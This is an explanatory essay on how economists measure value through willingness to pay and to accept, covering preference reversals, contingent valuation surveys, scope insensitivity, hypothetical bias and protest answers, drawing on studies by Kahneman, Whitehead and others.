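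If everyone's willingness to accept (WTA) were the same multiple of their willingness to pay (WTP), an analyst who knew the ratio could convert one into the other. Suppose Lena would pay $2 for a ticket and Omar $4, and each would sell for twice that, $4 and $8. Omar values the ticket twice as much by either measure. But if WTA and WTP are uncorrelated, Lena is as likely as Omar to name the higher selling price. Someone who wanted to give a spare ticket to whichever of them valued it more would choose Omar based on WTP but might easily choose Lena based on WTA. No conversion factor can fix this, because the two measures rank people differently.

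Averages are more reliable, so an economist could still use the figures of 68 and 90 percent to estimate what a large group would accept for such tickets from what it would pay. But equivalent income ranks individuals. If the same thing happened with health, whether Ann counted as worse off than Ben could depend on whether the interviewer asked what she would pay for full health or what she would accept to go without it.

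### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Prices can also put two goods in a different order from the one in which the same person would choose them. Psychologists, among them Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, reported this in 1971. Loomes and Pogrebna credit Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, with bringing it to the attention of economists. The experiments use pairs of bets like these:

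| | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 90% | $10 | $9 |
| Long shot | 30% | $30 | $9 |

When Kim chooses between the two bets, she takes the safer one. When she owns each bet and states the lowest price at which she would sell it, she asks $8 for the safer bet and $11 for the long shot. If those prices reflect what the bets are worth to her, she should have chosen the long shot. Psychologists call this mismatch between choice and price a preference reversal. Both figures are selling prices, so an endowment effect that raised them in the same proportion would not change which bet had the higher price, and would not explain her choice.

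A common explanation is that people put more weight on whichever feature of a bet resembles the answer they have to give. A price is an amount of money, so when Kim sets a price, the $30 prize has more influence on her answer. When she only has to pick a bet, the 90 percent chance of winning matters more.

Economists have tried to explain reversals away. Some suggested that people had too little reason to think carefully, but Grether and Plott found that reversals were, if anything, more frequent with real money at stake. Another explanation is that choices are partly random. Kim may be almost indifferent between the bets and might pick the long shot if she chose again tomorrow. But simple random error should lead about as many people to do the opposite, choosing the long shot and putting the higher price on the safer bet, and that pattern is usually much rarer. Collins and James (2015) therefore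 combine random choice with an effect of how people have to respond.

A third defence concerns the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which experimenters often use to obtain the selling prices. An honest answer under this mechanism is sure to be best only for someone who judges gambles by expected utility. For anyone else, a bet combined with a random price is a new gamble, and the best sum to name may not be what the original bet is worth to them. Kim could therefore have a consistent ranking and still name prices that rank the bets in the opposite order. She would not be inconsistent, but an analyst who relied on her prices would still get her ranking wrong.

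### Naming a price and expecting to enjoy something

The cost of staging a concert should make little difference to how much the audience enjoys it, while the temperature in the hall should make a lot. Amir, Ariely and Carmon (2008), in *The Dissociation Between Monetary Assessment and Predicted Utility*, described a student association's concert to 388 people. Some read that it cost the association $12,500 and others that it cost $45,000. The hall would be at either a comfortable 70 degrees Fahrenheit or an uncomfortable 95. Half of the participants said whether they would buy a ticket at each of 20 prices between $6 and $63, and half rated how much pleasure they expected on a scale from 1 to 10.

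The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary.

| | Effect of the association's costs | Effect of temperature |
|---|---|---|
| WTP for a ticket | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Expected pleasure | 0.025 | 1.675 |

Temperature had about six times as much effect on expected pleasure as on WTP. An organiser who looked only at WTP would conclude that the association's costs mattered more to the audience than a sweltering hall. Amir and colleagues think a question about money makes people think about the transaction, including what the seller paid and whether the price is fair, while a question about pleasure makes them imagine being in the hall.

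They tested this with 447 students just before a real student concert. Some first answered three questions about how comfortable the seats would be, who they might go with and where they hoped to sit. In that group, the association's costs no longer had a significant effect on WTP. The evidence that the questions made the difference is only borderline by the usual statistical standard. Still, it suggests that people can take the experience into account when they name a price, but often don't think to.

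Caring about the transaction can be reasonable. Amir and colleagues recall an experiment by Thaler, who asked people what they would pay for a beer to drink on the beach. They would pay considerably more if a friend was buying it from a fancy hotel than from a run-down grocery store. Someone who hates being overcharged has a real preference against paying hotel prices at a grocery, and their WTP correctly reflects it, although it doesn't measure how much they would like the beer. Amir and colleagues also recall an experiment in which Dan Ariely and his co-authors first asked people whether they would buy various products at a price made from two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The digits greatly affected the answers, and this effect can't be defended in the same way because the digits carried no information about the products.

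Alice Moon, who studies consumers at the Wharton School, found a still sharper conflict in work with Leif Nelson. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, she describes a lottery that gives either a $50 or a $100 bookshop gift card, with equal probability. People would pay less for the lottery than for a $50 card, even though the lottery guarantees a card worth at least $50. Yet they expect to enjoy the lottery as much as a $100 card. Moon's explanation is that people who name a sum consider what price the market would set, and this can outweigh how much they like the product.

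She recommends WTP for predicting what people will pay, and rating scales for measuring what they like. But the ratings in this example are also hard to trust. Half the time the lottery yields only the $50 card, so people should expect to enjoy it less than a certain $100, unless they greatly value the suspense. They offer less for the lottery than the value of either prize, yet rate it as highly as the better one. This is evidence against using WTP to measure liking, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

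### Where prices are steadier than choices

Consulting market prices can make people's answers less sensitive to context. Choices can change with features of the situation that arguably should not matter, such as whether a question is worded in terms of gains or losses, or whether an inferior third option is on the list. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, a paper in *Management Science*, reports 22 studies in which such features generally had less effect on willingness to pay and willingness to accept than on choices.

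One experiment offered 400 Americans two macarons on an earlier date or three macarons a week later. The earlier date was now for some people and 51 weeks away for others. Among those who chose between the offers, 43 percent preferred three macarons when the earlier date was now, and 88 percent did when it was 51 weeks away. Others said what they would pay for each offer, and the researchers counted the offer with the higher WTP as preferred. On that measure, the share preferring three macarons rose only from 76 to 88 percent.

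The researchers excluded people who would pay the same for both offers, but those who chose had no way to express indifference, which might have affected the comparison. A second experiment, with 200 people in the United Kingdom, therefore let them say they were indifferent. It offered three home-cleaning services on one date or six services four weeks later. The share choosing six services was 35 percent when the earlier date was the next day and 81 percent when it was 12 weeks away. Nearly everyone who named prices would pay more for the six services in both cases.

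The explanation is close to Moon's. Someone choosing between two offers compares them with each other, while someone naming a price also considers what similar things cost elsewhere. Six cleanings cost more than three in any market, so WTP favours six regardless of the date. The advantage should disappear for features that have little to do with price, such as whether a yogurt is cherry or blueberry.

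This counts partly in favour of WTP, because a measure that changes with the wording of the question is a poor guide to anything lasting, and WTP changes less. But WTP answers may be stable because people report the usual price rather than how much they value the item. For example, someone with guests arriving tomorrow may have a good reason to want three cleanings now rather than six next month. If that person's WTP is higher for the six because six normally cost more, the choice is better evidence of what they want.

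### Whether there is a value to recover

Many psychologists conclude that people often have no settled value before someone asks for one, and that they construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind, such as a prize, a market price or the heat of the hall. Different questions bring different things to mind, so on this view the answers should disagree. The experiment with social security numbers is strong evidence for this, because people who already knew what a product was worth to them would have had no reason to rely on two arbitrary digits.

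In a more moderate version, people have a rough range instead of an exact figure. Chapman and colleagues discuss one such theory, Cautious Utility. Suppose someone thinks a vase is worth between $30 and $60 to them. If they are cautious, they will pay at most $30 for it, since it may be worth only that much, and will sell it for no less than $60, since it may be worth that much. The gap between WTP and WTA then shows how unsure they are, and someone with strong but uncertain feelings about a thing could name a low WTP and a high WTA.

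Defenders of settled preferences reply that most experiments ask inexperienced people strange questions. Few people have ever had to name the lowest price they would take for a mug. Lunn and Lunn describe a 2003 study by the economist John List, which found a smaller gap between WTA and WTP among dealers at a sports card show, who buy and sell regularly. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler made the gap disappear in 2005 by using different experimental procedures, and others have reduced it with training or repeated trading. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, also made preference reversals less frequent in experiments that varied the form of the answer, the type of market and the incentives.

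These results show that some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the task, but not that practice helps people discover their own values, because practice also teaches them what other people pay. In auctions with repeated rounds, people adjust their bids after learning what others bid. A card dealer may ask nearly the same sum to sell a card as they would offer to buy it because both are close to the going rate, whatever the card means to them. Researchers could test the two explanations by letting similar groups practise in markets with different prices. If people are discovering their own values, the groups should end up with the same average valuation, but if they are taking the price as a cue, each group should drift towards the price it saw.

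Better procedures don't always make the answers agree. Participants in the YouGov surveys had extensive training, had to answer comprehension questions correctly and played for real money, but their WTP and WTA were still almost unrelated. In the experiment by Shogren and colleagues, repeated trading closed the gap between WTP and WTA for mugs but not for health risks. Practice is also hardest to get for the goods that public decisions most need valued, such as a cleaner lake, because nobody buys and sells them often enough to become good at pricing them.

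If people have a range in mind, an analyst could ask for both sums and report the interval between them. For the vase that would be $30 to $60, which is less convenient than a single number but closer to what the owner knows. The method would fail for the 30 percent of participants in the YouGov surveys who would sell a ticket for less than they would pay for it. Some of them may have made a mistake, but 65 percent of those who priced one ticket this way did the same with the other.

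## What people express when they name a price in a survey

Economists rely on contingent valuation most for the goods that people have least practice pricing. An economist can estimate what a beach is worth to its visitors from the time and money they spend on trips there. But someone in Ohio who never plans to visit Alaska may still care whether oil covers its coast, and nothing they buy will show that they care. Economists call the value such people place on the coast non-use value, or existence value. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, points out that surveys are the only way to estimate it, because there is no behaviour to observe.

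Such estimates became worth disputing in 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. If 90 million households would each have paid $30 to prevent a spill like that, the loss would come to $2.7 billion, and every extra dollar in the average answer would add $90 million. According to Whitehead, Exxon hired consultants to produce studies that would discredit the method, while many of the method's defenders were working for the State of Alaska. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) recount in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel of social scientists in 1992 to judge how reliable such surveys were.

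In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that a good survey could give a court a starting point for assessing damages, including non-use value. They said such a survey should ask people how they would vote on a measure with a stated cost, rather than ask them to name a sum, and that the answers should vary with the size of the damage. Economists call a check for this a scope test.

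### How votes become a sum

Suppose a survey describes a plan to prevent oil spills and asks three groups whether they would vote for it if it raised their taxes by $10, $30 or $60. The shares saying yes are 70, 40 and 20 percent. It follows that about 30 percent of people would pay at least $10 but not $30, 20 percent would pay at least $30 but not $60, and 20 percent would pay $60 or more. If an analyst credits each person with only the lowest sum that fits the votes, the average is

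0.3 × $10 + 0.2 × $30 + 0.2 × $60 = $21

This is the Turnbull estimate, a lower bound on the average. The true average could be much higher, because nobody asked how much more than $60 the last fifth of respondents would pay. The votes also don't distinguish people who are indifferent to the coast from those who refuse on principle to put a price on it.

Real votes are messier than these. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reconstructed 120 data sets from 51 published articles. On average, 23 percent of respondents still said yes at the highest price. In 22 percent of the comparisons between neighbouring prices, more people accepted the higher price than the lower one. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how an analyst fills in what the votes leave out. Averaged over all the data sets, one common curve-fitting method gave a figure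 more than three times the Turnbull estimate.

### Birds, lakes and moral satisfaction

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), the second edition of a 1992 work whose copyright Exxon held, contains the best-known scope test. The survey asked people what they would pay for nets to cover oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning. Some respondents read that 2,000 birds died this way each year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Economists call it scope insensitivity when people give nearly the same answer despite a large change in the quantity at stake.

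Scope elasticity is a measure of how sensitive WTP is to quantity. It is roughly the percentage by which WTP rises when the quantity rises by 1 percent. An elasticity of 1 means that people would pay twice as much for twice as many birds, and 0 means that the number of birds makes no difference to what they would pay. When a survey compares two quantities, the elasticity is the logarithm of the ratio of payments divided by the logarithm of the ratio of quantities. The table applies this formula to four results brought together in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999).

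| Good | Ratio of quantities | Ratio of payments | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected in four western US states | 57 | 1.28 | 0.06 |
| Reduction in the risk from chlorinated drinking water | about 600 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Road injuries prevented in the United Kingdom | 3 | 1.29 | 0.23 |

A related problem is embedding, in which the value people put on a good depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of something larger. Michael Kemp and Christopher Maxwell asked one group what they would pay to protect the coast of Alaska from oil spills, and the average answer was $85. When they asked people to set a sum for environmental protection in general and then divide it among narrower causes, the coast of Alaska received 29 cents. The lower figure is no more trustworthy than the higher one, because repeated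 division produces small sums whatever the causes are. Someone who splits $100 evenly among ten environmental causes, and then each share among ten smaller causes, will give $1 to each of the smaller causes.

In 1992 Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed that people who state a payment for a public good are buying moral satisfaction. In their earlier survey, people in Toronto offered only slightly more to clean every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean the lakes of a single region. If people want the feeling of having helped, which economists call a warm glow, cleaning one region's lakes may give them nearly all of it. The desire for this feeling is a real preference, and a stated payment could measure it accurately. But a government that added up these payments to decide how many lakes to clean would be counting the pleasure of contributing, which hardly depends on the number of lakes.

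### Dollars as expressions of an attitude

Kahneman and colleagues later offered a more general account, based on the idea of an attitude in social psychology. An attitude is a tendency to evaluate something with favour or disfavour. At its core is a feeling, which can be positive or negative, weak or strong. People have attitudes to historical figures and abstract ideas as well as to things they could buy, and they can express the same attitude by smiling, voting, giving a rating or naming a sum of money. On this account, any such answer, X, has three parts:

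X = A + S + e

A person's answer to a survey question about a public issue combines their underlying feeling about the issue, whatever is specific to the kind of answer requested (a sum of money or a rating of importance), and error. If the underlying feeling is by far the largest part, people's answers about money and about importance should rank public issues in nearly the same order.

Kahneman and Ilana Ritov tested this prediction with 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. They described 37 environmental and other public problems, each with a headline and a proposed intervention. In one, the headline was that pollution was threatening the peregrine falcon, and the intervention was a special program to protect it. Each visitor judged between 9 and 19 problems on only one of four scales: the amount they would pay for the intervention, their political support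 for it, the satisfaction they would expect from contributing, or the importance of the problem as a public issue. Kahneman and Ritov then ranked the problems by the average answer on each scale.

The table gives the correlations between these rankings. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which estimate how closely each ranking would match one from another sample of visitors who answered the same question.

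| | WTP | Support | Importance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTP | (0.87) | | | |
| Support | 0.84 | (0.85) | | |
| Importance | 0.76 | 0.84 | (0.88) | |
| Satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | (0.90) |

The ranking by stated payment matched the ranking by political support about as well as either would match a repeat measurement of itself. It matched the ranking by importance a little less closely. A rough correction for noise, which divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, gives 0.98 for payment and support and 0.87 for payment and importance. Kahneman and colleagues call the measures almost interchangeable. That seems right for payment and support, but the difference between payment and felt importance may not be only noise.

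All of these are correlations between group averages. No visitor used more than one scale, so the study can't show that the people who would pay most for the falcon were the ones who considered it most important. A similar mix of richer and poorer visitors judged each problem, so the averages also hide the differences in wealth that make payments misleading when we compare individuals.

John Payne and his co-authors asked 190 people to value five goods, such as clean air in the Grand Canyon and the preservation of wolves. Each person either stated payments or gave ratings, then used the other method two weeks later. For a typical person, the correlation across the five goods was 0.69 between two rating scales and 0.51 between a rating scale and the stated payment. One person's payments are therefore a much less certain guide to what that person thinks important than the averages suggest.

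Jurors, like survey respondents, put sums on things without buying anything. Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein described 28 cases of injury from faulty products to 899 jury-eligible adults. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, some rated how severely it deserved punishment, and some set punitive damages in dollars. The ranking of cases by median award correlated 0.80 with the ranking by outrage and 0.92 with the ranking by punishment. Consumer theory doesn't explain why jurors' awards track ratings so closely, but the attitude account covers both jurors and survey respondents.

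If the account is right, a stated payment can reflect how important a topic feels to people without reflecting how much of it is at stake. An official could infer from the $80 in the bird study that people find it distressing when birds drown in oil, and perhaps that this troubles them more than some other problem does, but could not use the figure to decide whether to cover one pond or a hundred.

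### Why the number of birds hardly matters

Kahneman and colleagues think that respondents picture a single typical case, such as an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers. Their feeling about that bird determines their answer, and they picture the same thing whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying. People seem to judge other things this way too. Their overall judgement of a painful medical procedure, for example, depends on what a typical moment was like and very little on how long the procedure lasted.

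Quantity has more effect when a researcher draws attention to it, for example by asking the same person about several quantities. Even then, people seem to add an amount for a larger quantity when they should multiply. In unpublished research, Kahneman and Ritov told people that a species' population in a nature reserve had fallen by a certain percentage, and varied both the species and the percentage. Suppose people would give $12 to reverse a small decline in dolphins and $4 to reverse the same decline in a less popular animal. If they thought a larger decline was twice as serious, we would expect them to give $24 and $8. The actual pattern was closer to $16 and $8, with the larger decline adding about the same amount for every species. Ratings of importance followed the same pattern.

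How important a problem feels can depend on what else a person has in mind. A hundred visitors to the Exploratorium rated the importance of either damage to coral reefs or a rise in myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly, then considered both problems before rating the other. On a scale from 0 to 6, the reefs scored 3.78 when rated first and 3.62 when rated second, while myeloma scored 3.24 when rated first and 4.26 when rated second. People who consider one problem alone probably compare it with others of the same kind, and reef damage stands out among ecological problems while myeloma seems minor among diseases. People's general priorities have much effect only when they consider both problems together.

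The order of presentation also affected payments. In another group, the average WTP for the myeloma program was $69 when it came first and $109 when it came second. People's choices also differed from their stated payments. When Kahneman and Ritov paired ecological with public health problems, people chose the health program 66 percent of the time, but only 41 percent of those who named different sums for the two would pay more for it. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that there is no stable order of preferences to measure, a version of the view that people construct preferences when asked for them.

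### How arbitrary the sums are

Dollar answers are also hard to compare between people, because the scale has no upper limit and respondents have no agreed starting point. Two people might feel exactly the same about three problems, but one might offer $10, $20 and $40 and the other $50, $100 and $200. In the 37-issue study, differences between the problems accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in stated payments, compared with 8 to 16 percent for the other scales. When Kahneman and Ritov replaced each person's sums with a ranking, the share rose to 23 percent, close to the figures for the other scales when those were also converted to rankings. The sums were therefore informative about how each person ordered the problems, though their general level was mostly noise.

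Kahneman and colleagues report that, in the studies that have checked, stated payments usually have little or no correlation with income. Income should explain some of the variation in the amounts people state, so this finding casts doubt on whether their answers measure willingness to pay at all.

An arbitrary number in the question can also shift the answers. In an experiment by Donald Green and his co-authors, some people first said whether they would pay $5 to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills, and then named the most they would pay. Their average was $20.30. Among people who first considered $400, it was $143.12. Psychologists call this anchoring. It is a problem for the NOAA panel's advice to use votes, since every vote has to mention a price. For two public goods, the average that the researchers inferred from yes-or-no answers was about four times the average that people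 named when nobody had suggested a price.

Anchoring explains this difference more simply than the view, held by economists who favour votes, that a vote gives people a better reason to answer truthfully. The same experiment included factual questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood in California, which nobody has a financial reason to misstate. There too, the average inferred from yes-or-no answers was about three times the average of people's own estimates, which anchoring also explains.

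### What defenders of the surveys reply

*Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) lists 13 explanations for scope insensitivity, several of which are compatible with well-ordered preferences. The most obvious is diminishing value. One survey about the giant panda found that people would pay 72 cents per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat, but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. Someone who wants pandas to survive may reasonably stop caring about extra land once the pandas have enough.

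The bird study is harder to explain in this way. Saving 2,000 birds would have to be worth $80 and saving another 198,000 only $8, which is strange for anyone who minds that birds suffer. A better defence is that the survey also described the deaths as a share of the whole bird population, and the share was small in all three versions. Respondents who paid more attention to the share than to the number would have seen the three problems as similar.

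Economists such as Michael Hanemann also point to substitutes and limited budgets. A household that has already agreed to pay for cleaner rivers has less money left for lakes and may feel less need for clean ones, so it will offer less for them than if asked about lakes alone. Kahneman and colleagues object that the sums are too small to strain anyone's income, and that reminding people of substitutes hardly changes their answers. They add that polluters would benefit if cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes really did satisfy the public's demand for clean lakes. Alan Randall and John Hoehn reply that most of a household's income goes to fixed expenses, so the relevant budget is much smaller than its total wealth. This is a reasonable explanation for a drop from $85 to $50, but a much less convincing one for a drop from $85 to 29 cents.

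These disagreements lead to a stricter test than whether WTP goes up. Suppose a program protects both birds and fish. Apart from a small adjustment for income, what people would pay for the whole program should equal what they would pay for the birds plus what they would pay for the fish if the birds were already safe. Diminishing value and substitution can't explain a failure of this adding-up test, because the second payment already reflects them. William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train ran such a test and reported that the answers did not add up. Whitehead replies that their data were very poor, with a key estimate of $434 that could plausibly have been anywhere from $234 to $2,062. He also acknowledges that his first published criticism of the test contained a statistical error.

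Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell attribute more of the problem to survey design. Respondents may be valuing something other than what the researcher meant to describe. If they think a plan to save 2,000 birds will probably work but a plan to save 200,000 probably won't, they may sensibly offer similar amounts for both. Or they may treat a small spill as a symbol of all pollution.

Lopes and Kipperberg examined explanations of this kind in a survey about oil spills in Arctic Norway, where separate groups valued the prevention of a small, medium, large or very large spill. At first only the two extremes differed significantly, with averages of 1,086 kroner for the small spill and 1,869 for the very large one. The answers became more sensitive to size when they accounted for how likely respondents thought prevention was to work, and when they excluded some respondents based on follow-up questions.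 This supports the claim that misunderstanding hides some sensitivity. But they made these adjustments after the survey, when many were possible, so the result is weaker evidence than sensitivity found by an analysis planned in advance.

Carson and his colleagues had earlier tested more directly whether people take account of quantity. People said they would pay more to repair the damage that the pesticide DDT had done to four species near Los Angeles than to repair the damage to two of them. But those two were obscure fish, and the other two were the peregrine falcon and the bald eagle. As Kahneman and colleagues point out, respondents may have cared more about the birds, so the result doesn't show that they were responding to the number of species.

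### Scope tests across many studies

Scope tests did not go better as practice improved after the NOAA panel, which suggests that poor design is not the main cause of failure. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of an environmental good. Overall, 54 percent failed, and the failure rate rose from 49 percent for studies from 1987 to 2001 to 59 percent for those from 2001 to 2016.

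In many of the studies that passed, the amount people would pay was only slightly sensitive to the quantity of the good. Burrows and colleagues could calculate elasticities for 21 studies, and 12 of them were below 0.2. At an elasticity of 0.2, people would pay 58 percent more for ten times as much of the good. Only three studies had elasticities above 0.5, the level at which people would pay about three times as much for ten times the quantity.

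Whitehead disputes the review on several grounds. He notes that it counts one study as a failure although the study's own abstract reports a pass, and that there is no objective reason to treat 0.2 or 0.5 as a threshold, since economic theory allows any elasticity between 0 and 1. He is right about thresholds, but this does little to support the surveys. If even an elasticity of 0.02 is compatible with settled preferences, passing a scope test is not good evidence that the answers measure such preferences, because a vague feeling plus a slight adjustment for size would produce the same result.

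He also objects that Burrows and colleagues left out tests in which the same person values several quantities. People are more likely to pass these tests, as Kahneman and colleagues would expect, because the repeated questions draw attention to quantity. It isn't clear whether these answers deserve more trust than answers from people who see only one quantity. A respondent who sees several may only be trying to look consistent, but also has information that a thoughtful person would want before deciding.

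Both sides have had a financial stake in the argument. After its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP funded the book that contains the review. Whitehead discloses that he worked on a survey for the State of Florida's case against BP.

In November 2025, Whitehead and colleagues published results that don't clearly favour either side. Their data sets allowed 52 tests in which theory predicts which of two groups should pay more. Only nine of these concerned the scope of a policy, while others concerned risks to health, real versus hypothetical payment, and payment schedules. The share of significant results depended heavily on the statistical method. At the 90 percent confidence level, 60 percent of the tests were significant with the Turnbull estimate, 73 percent with a similar method, and between 26 and 38 percent with four methods that fit a curve or line to the votes. With one popular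 curve-fitting method, five of the nine scope tests failed.

Whitehead and colleagues warn against treating these figures as conclusive about contingent valuation, since larger samples and better statistical models might have turned some failures into passes. They recommend that researchers report several estimates, and suggest having each person vote several times instead of once. In a study of forest protection that Whitehead ran with Christopher Giguere and Chris Moore, the data passed the scope test with a series of votes but not with single votes.

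### Saying and paying

All these sums are hypothetical, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do, a difference called hypothetical bias. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues compared stated with actual payments in 28 studies that used the same method to obtain both. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but a few extreme cases, including a ratio of 25, raised the average to 2.60. The common belief that people overstate their WTP by a factor of two or three therefore fits the average but exaggerates the typical result.

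The bias also grows with the amount stated. In the simplest equation that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated payment of $7.18 predicts an actual payment of $3.89, and a stated $26.55 predicts $10.24. The second stated payment is 3.7 times the first, but the actual payment it predicts is only 2.6 times as large. Dividing every answer by the same number would therefore keep the answers in the right order but still exaggerate the relative differences between them.

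For ordinary products the bias is smaller. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that people overstated their WTP by 21 percent on average, and by more for expensive and specialised products. The bias was about 10 percentage points lower when people were asked directly what they would pay than with indirect methods, such as choice experiments, although marketing textbooks advise against asking directly. Murphy and colleagues had found less bias with choice questions, but they included public goods and counted yes-or-no votes as choices. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a newer analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, estimates that people overstate their WTP by a factor of two.

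The bias may not affect some comparisons. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes work by John List and his co-authors, who found no evidence of bias in the value people placed on a good's individual features. People might overstate how likely they are to buy a phone, for example, but accurately report how much more they would pay for extra memory.

These analyses treat the actual payment as the true value, which is reasonable for a phone but doubtful for a wetland. Someone who values the wetland at $50 may give nothing because they hope others will pay for it. So part of the difference between what people say they would pay toward a shared cause and what they actually give could reflect reluctance to pay for everyone else's benefit rather than exaggeration.

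Votes on a tax give respondents a reason to answer truthfully if they believe their answers will count. Suppose Dana would pay at most $40 for a wetland reserve. If a binding vote will decide whether everyone pays a tax and gets the reserve, her best answer is yes at $30 and no at $50. A false answer could only help bring about the result she likes less. But if a charity asks what she would give, she might name a large sum to encourage it to start the project and later decline to pay. Economists call a survey consequential if respondents think it could affect what happens.

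Several techniques seem to reduce the bias. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies and found a smaller difference between hypothetical and real spending when researchers told people that their answers mattered, or used cheap talk, a script warning that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Stressing the importance of honest answers reduced the difference by 95 percent, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*. Researchers can also ask respondents how certain they are and count only the confident ones as willing to pay. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) found that this can remove the bias completely or even overcorrect it.

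Removing hypothetical bias would not necessarily make people sensitive to scope. Carson and Theodore Groves expect consequential surveys to do better on scope tests, because respondents have a reason to think about what they would get. But people can express feelings with real money too. Someone who pictures one oil-soaked bird, says they would donate $80, and then donates it shows no hypothetical bias, but might have given the same $80 for a hundred times as many birds. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that many real payments express feelings in this way, though all their evidence comes from hypothetical questions.

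They propose asking the public to compare cases of environmental damage instead of naming sums. Experts and officials would first agree on dollar values for a small set of imaginary cases, ranging from minor to catastrophic, taking into account public attitudes and the extent and duration of the damage, among other things. After a real spill, a survey would ask people to compare it with those cases by rating its importance or their support for action. If respondents placed it between a case valued at $20 million and one valued at $50 million, the damages would fall in that range.

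## Values that people refuse to price

Some people don't give a usable sum when a valuation survey asks what they would pay. They leave the question blank or answer zero, and explain that nobody should have to pay for clean air, or that money has nothing to do with whether an animal suffers. Researchers call these protest answers. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, cite a review of 157 studies in which protest answers made up 18 percent of answers on average and up to 59 percent.

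A zero can also come from someone who doesn't want the good, so surveys usually ask people why they answered zero. Analysts treat "I can't afford it" and "I don't care about this" as real zeros. They count a zero as a protest if the person says that the government should pay, that it is unfair to ask, or that money can't settle the matter. Many analysts then drop the protesters from the sample.

Suppose 80 out of 100 people would pay an average of $50 to protect a marsh, and the other 20 protest by answering zero. The average is $40 if the analyst keeps the zeros and $50 if they are dropped. Dropping them means assuming that the protesters would have paid the same as everyone else. If the marsh were worth $200 to each protester, the average would be $80.

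Frey and Pirscher surveyed 1,335 people in Germany who were neither vegetarian nor vegan, recruited mostly through a university mailing list. They asked how much extra people would pay for eggs and meat if the animals had been treated better. For example, people said how much they would add to the €1.32 price of six eggs if farmers raised the male chicks instead of killing them on their first day. They also asked people for their reasons, including those who named a positive sum. About 32 percent gave a protest reason, but only 9 percent both gave one and answered zero. So most protesters named a positive sum, which an ordinary survey would have counted as their willingness to pay.

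| Average extra payment | Everyone | Without protesters who answered zero | Without any protesters | Without unusually high answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing male chicks (six eggs) | €0.97 | €1.01 | €1.02 | €0.58 |
| More space for pigs | €2.89 | €3.09 | €3.01 | €2.10 |
| Pain relief for castrated piglets | €2.61 | €2.82 | €2.78 | €1.72 |
| More space for chickens | €1.03 | €1.07 | €1.04 | €0.65 |

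In this survey, dropping the protesters who answered zero raised the averages by 4 to 8 percent, while dropping the unusually high answers of a few enthusiasts lowered them by 27 to 40 percent.

A protest answer doesn't always mean that the person cares especially about the subject. Protesters scored slightly lower than other participants on a scale of environmental concern. About a fifth of the reasons people gave for answering zero were that animal welfare is a moral question that money cannot regulate. Others wanted more information or thought the government should deal with the problem. Some objected only to paying for one improvement at a time, and wrote that they would pay around €10 for a guarantee that the animal had been well treated in every way.

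### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff defends people who refuse on principle. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he argues that a survey of this kind asks them the wrong sort of question. He starts from the claim that people act in two roles. *The citizen and consumer perspectives* quotes a passage in which he says that he pursues his own goals as a consumer and cares about the good of the community as a citizen. He once asked his students about a ski resort that Disney planned to build in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have liked to visit the resort and few would have visited the valley as it was, but almost all thought it would be wrong to build there.

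Economists can reply that each student has one set of preferences, which covers both skiing and wilderness, and that the reasons behind those preferences don't matter. The economist Myrick Freeman points out that nobody who studies the demand for cars asks how much of it comes from a desire for prestige. Nyborg (1996), in *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, answers that economics already assumes two rankings. A utility function represents a person's own interests, and a social welfare function represents somebody's view of what is best for everyone. Any voter can form such a view, so anyone may have both rankings.

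She also describes an experiment in which Icek Ajzen and his co-authors had people unscramble sentences before a valuation survey. People whose sentences were mostly about helping others said they would pay more for a public good of little use to them than people whose sentences were about individualism. The sentences did not affect what people said they would pay for a private good. This result supports the idea that context can put people into one role or the other, but only modestly, because researchers have often failed to replicate experiments that used similar sentences to influence behaviour.

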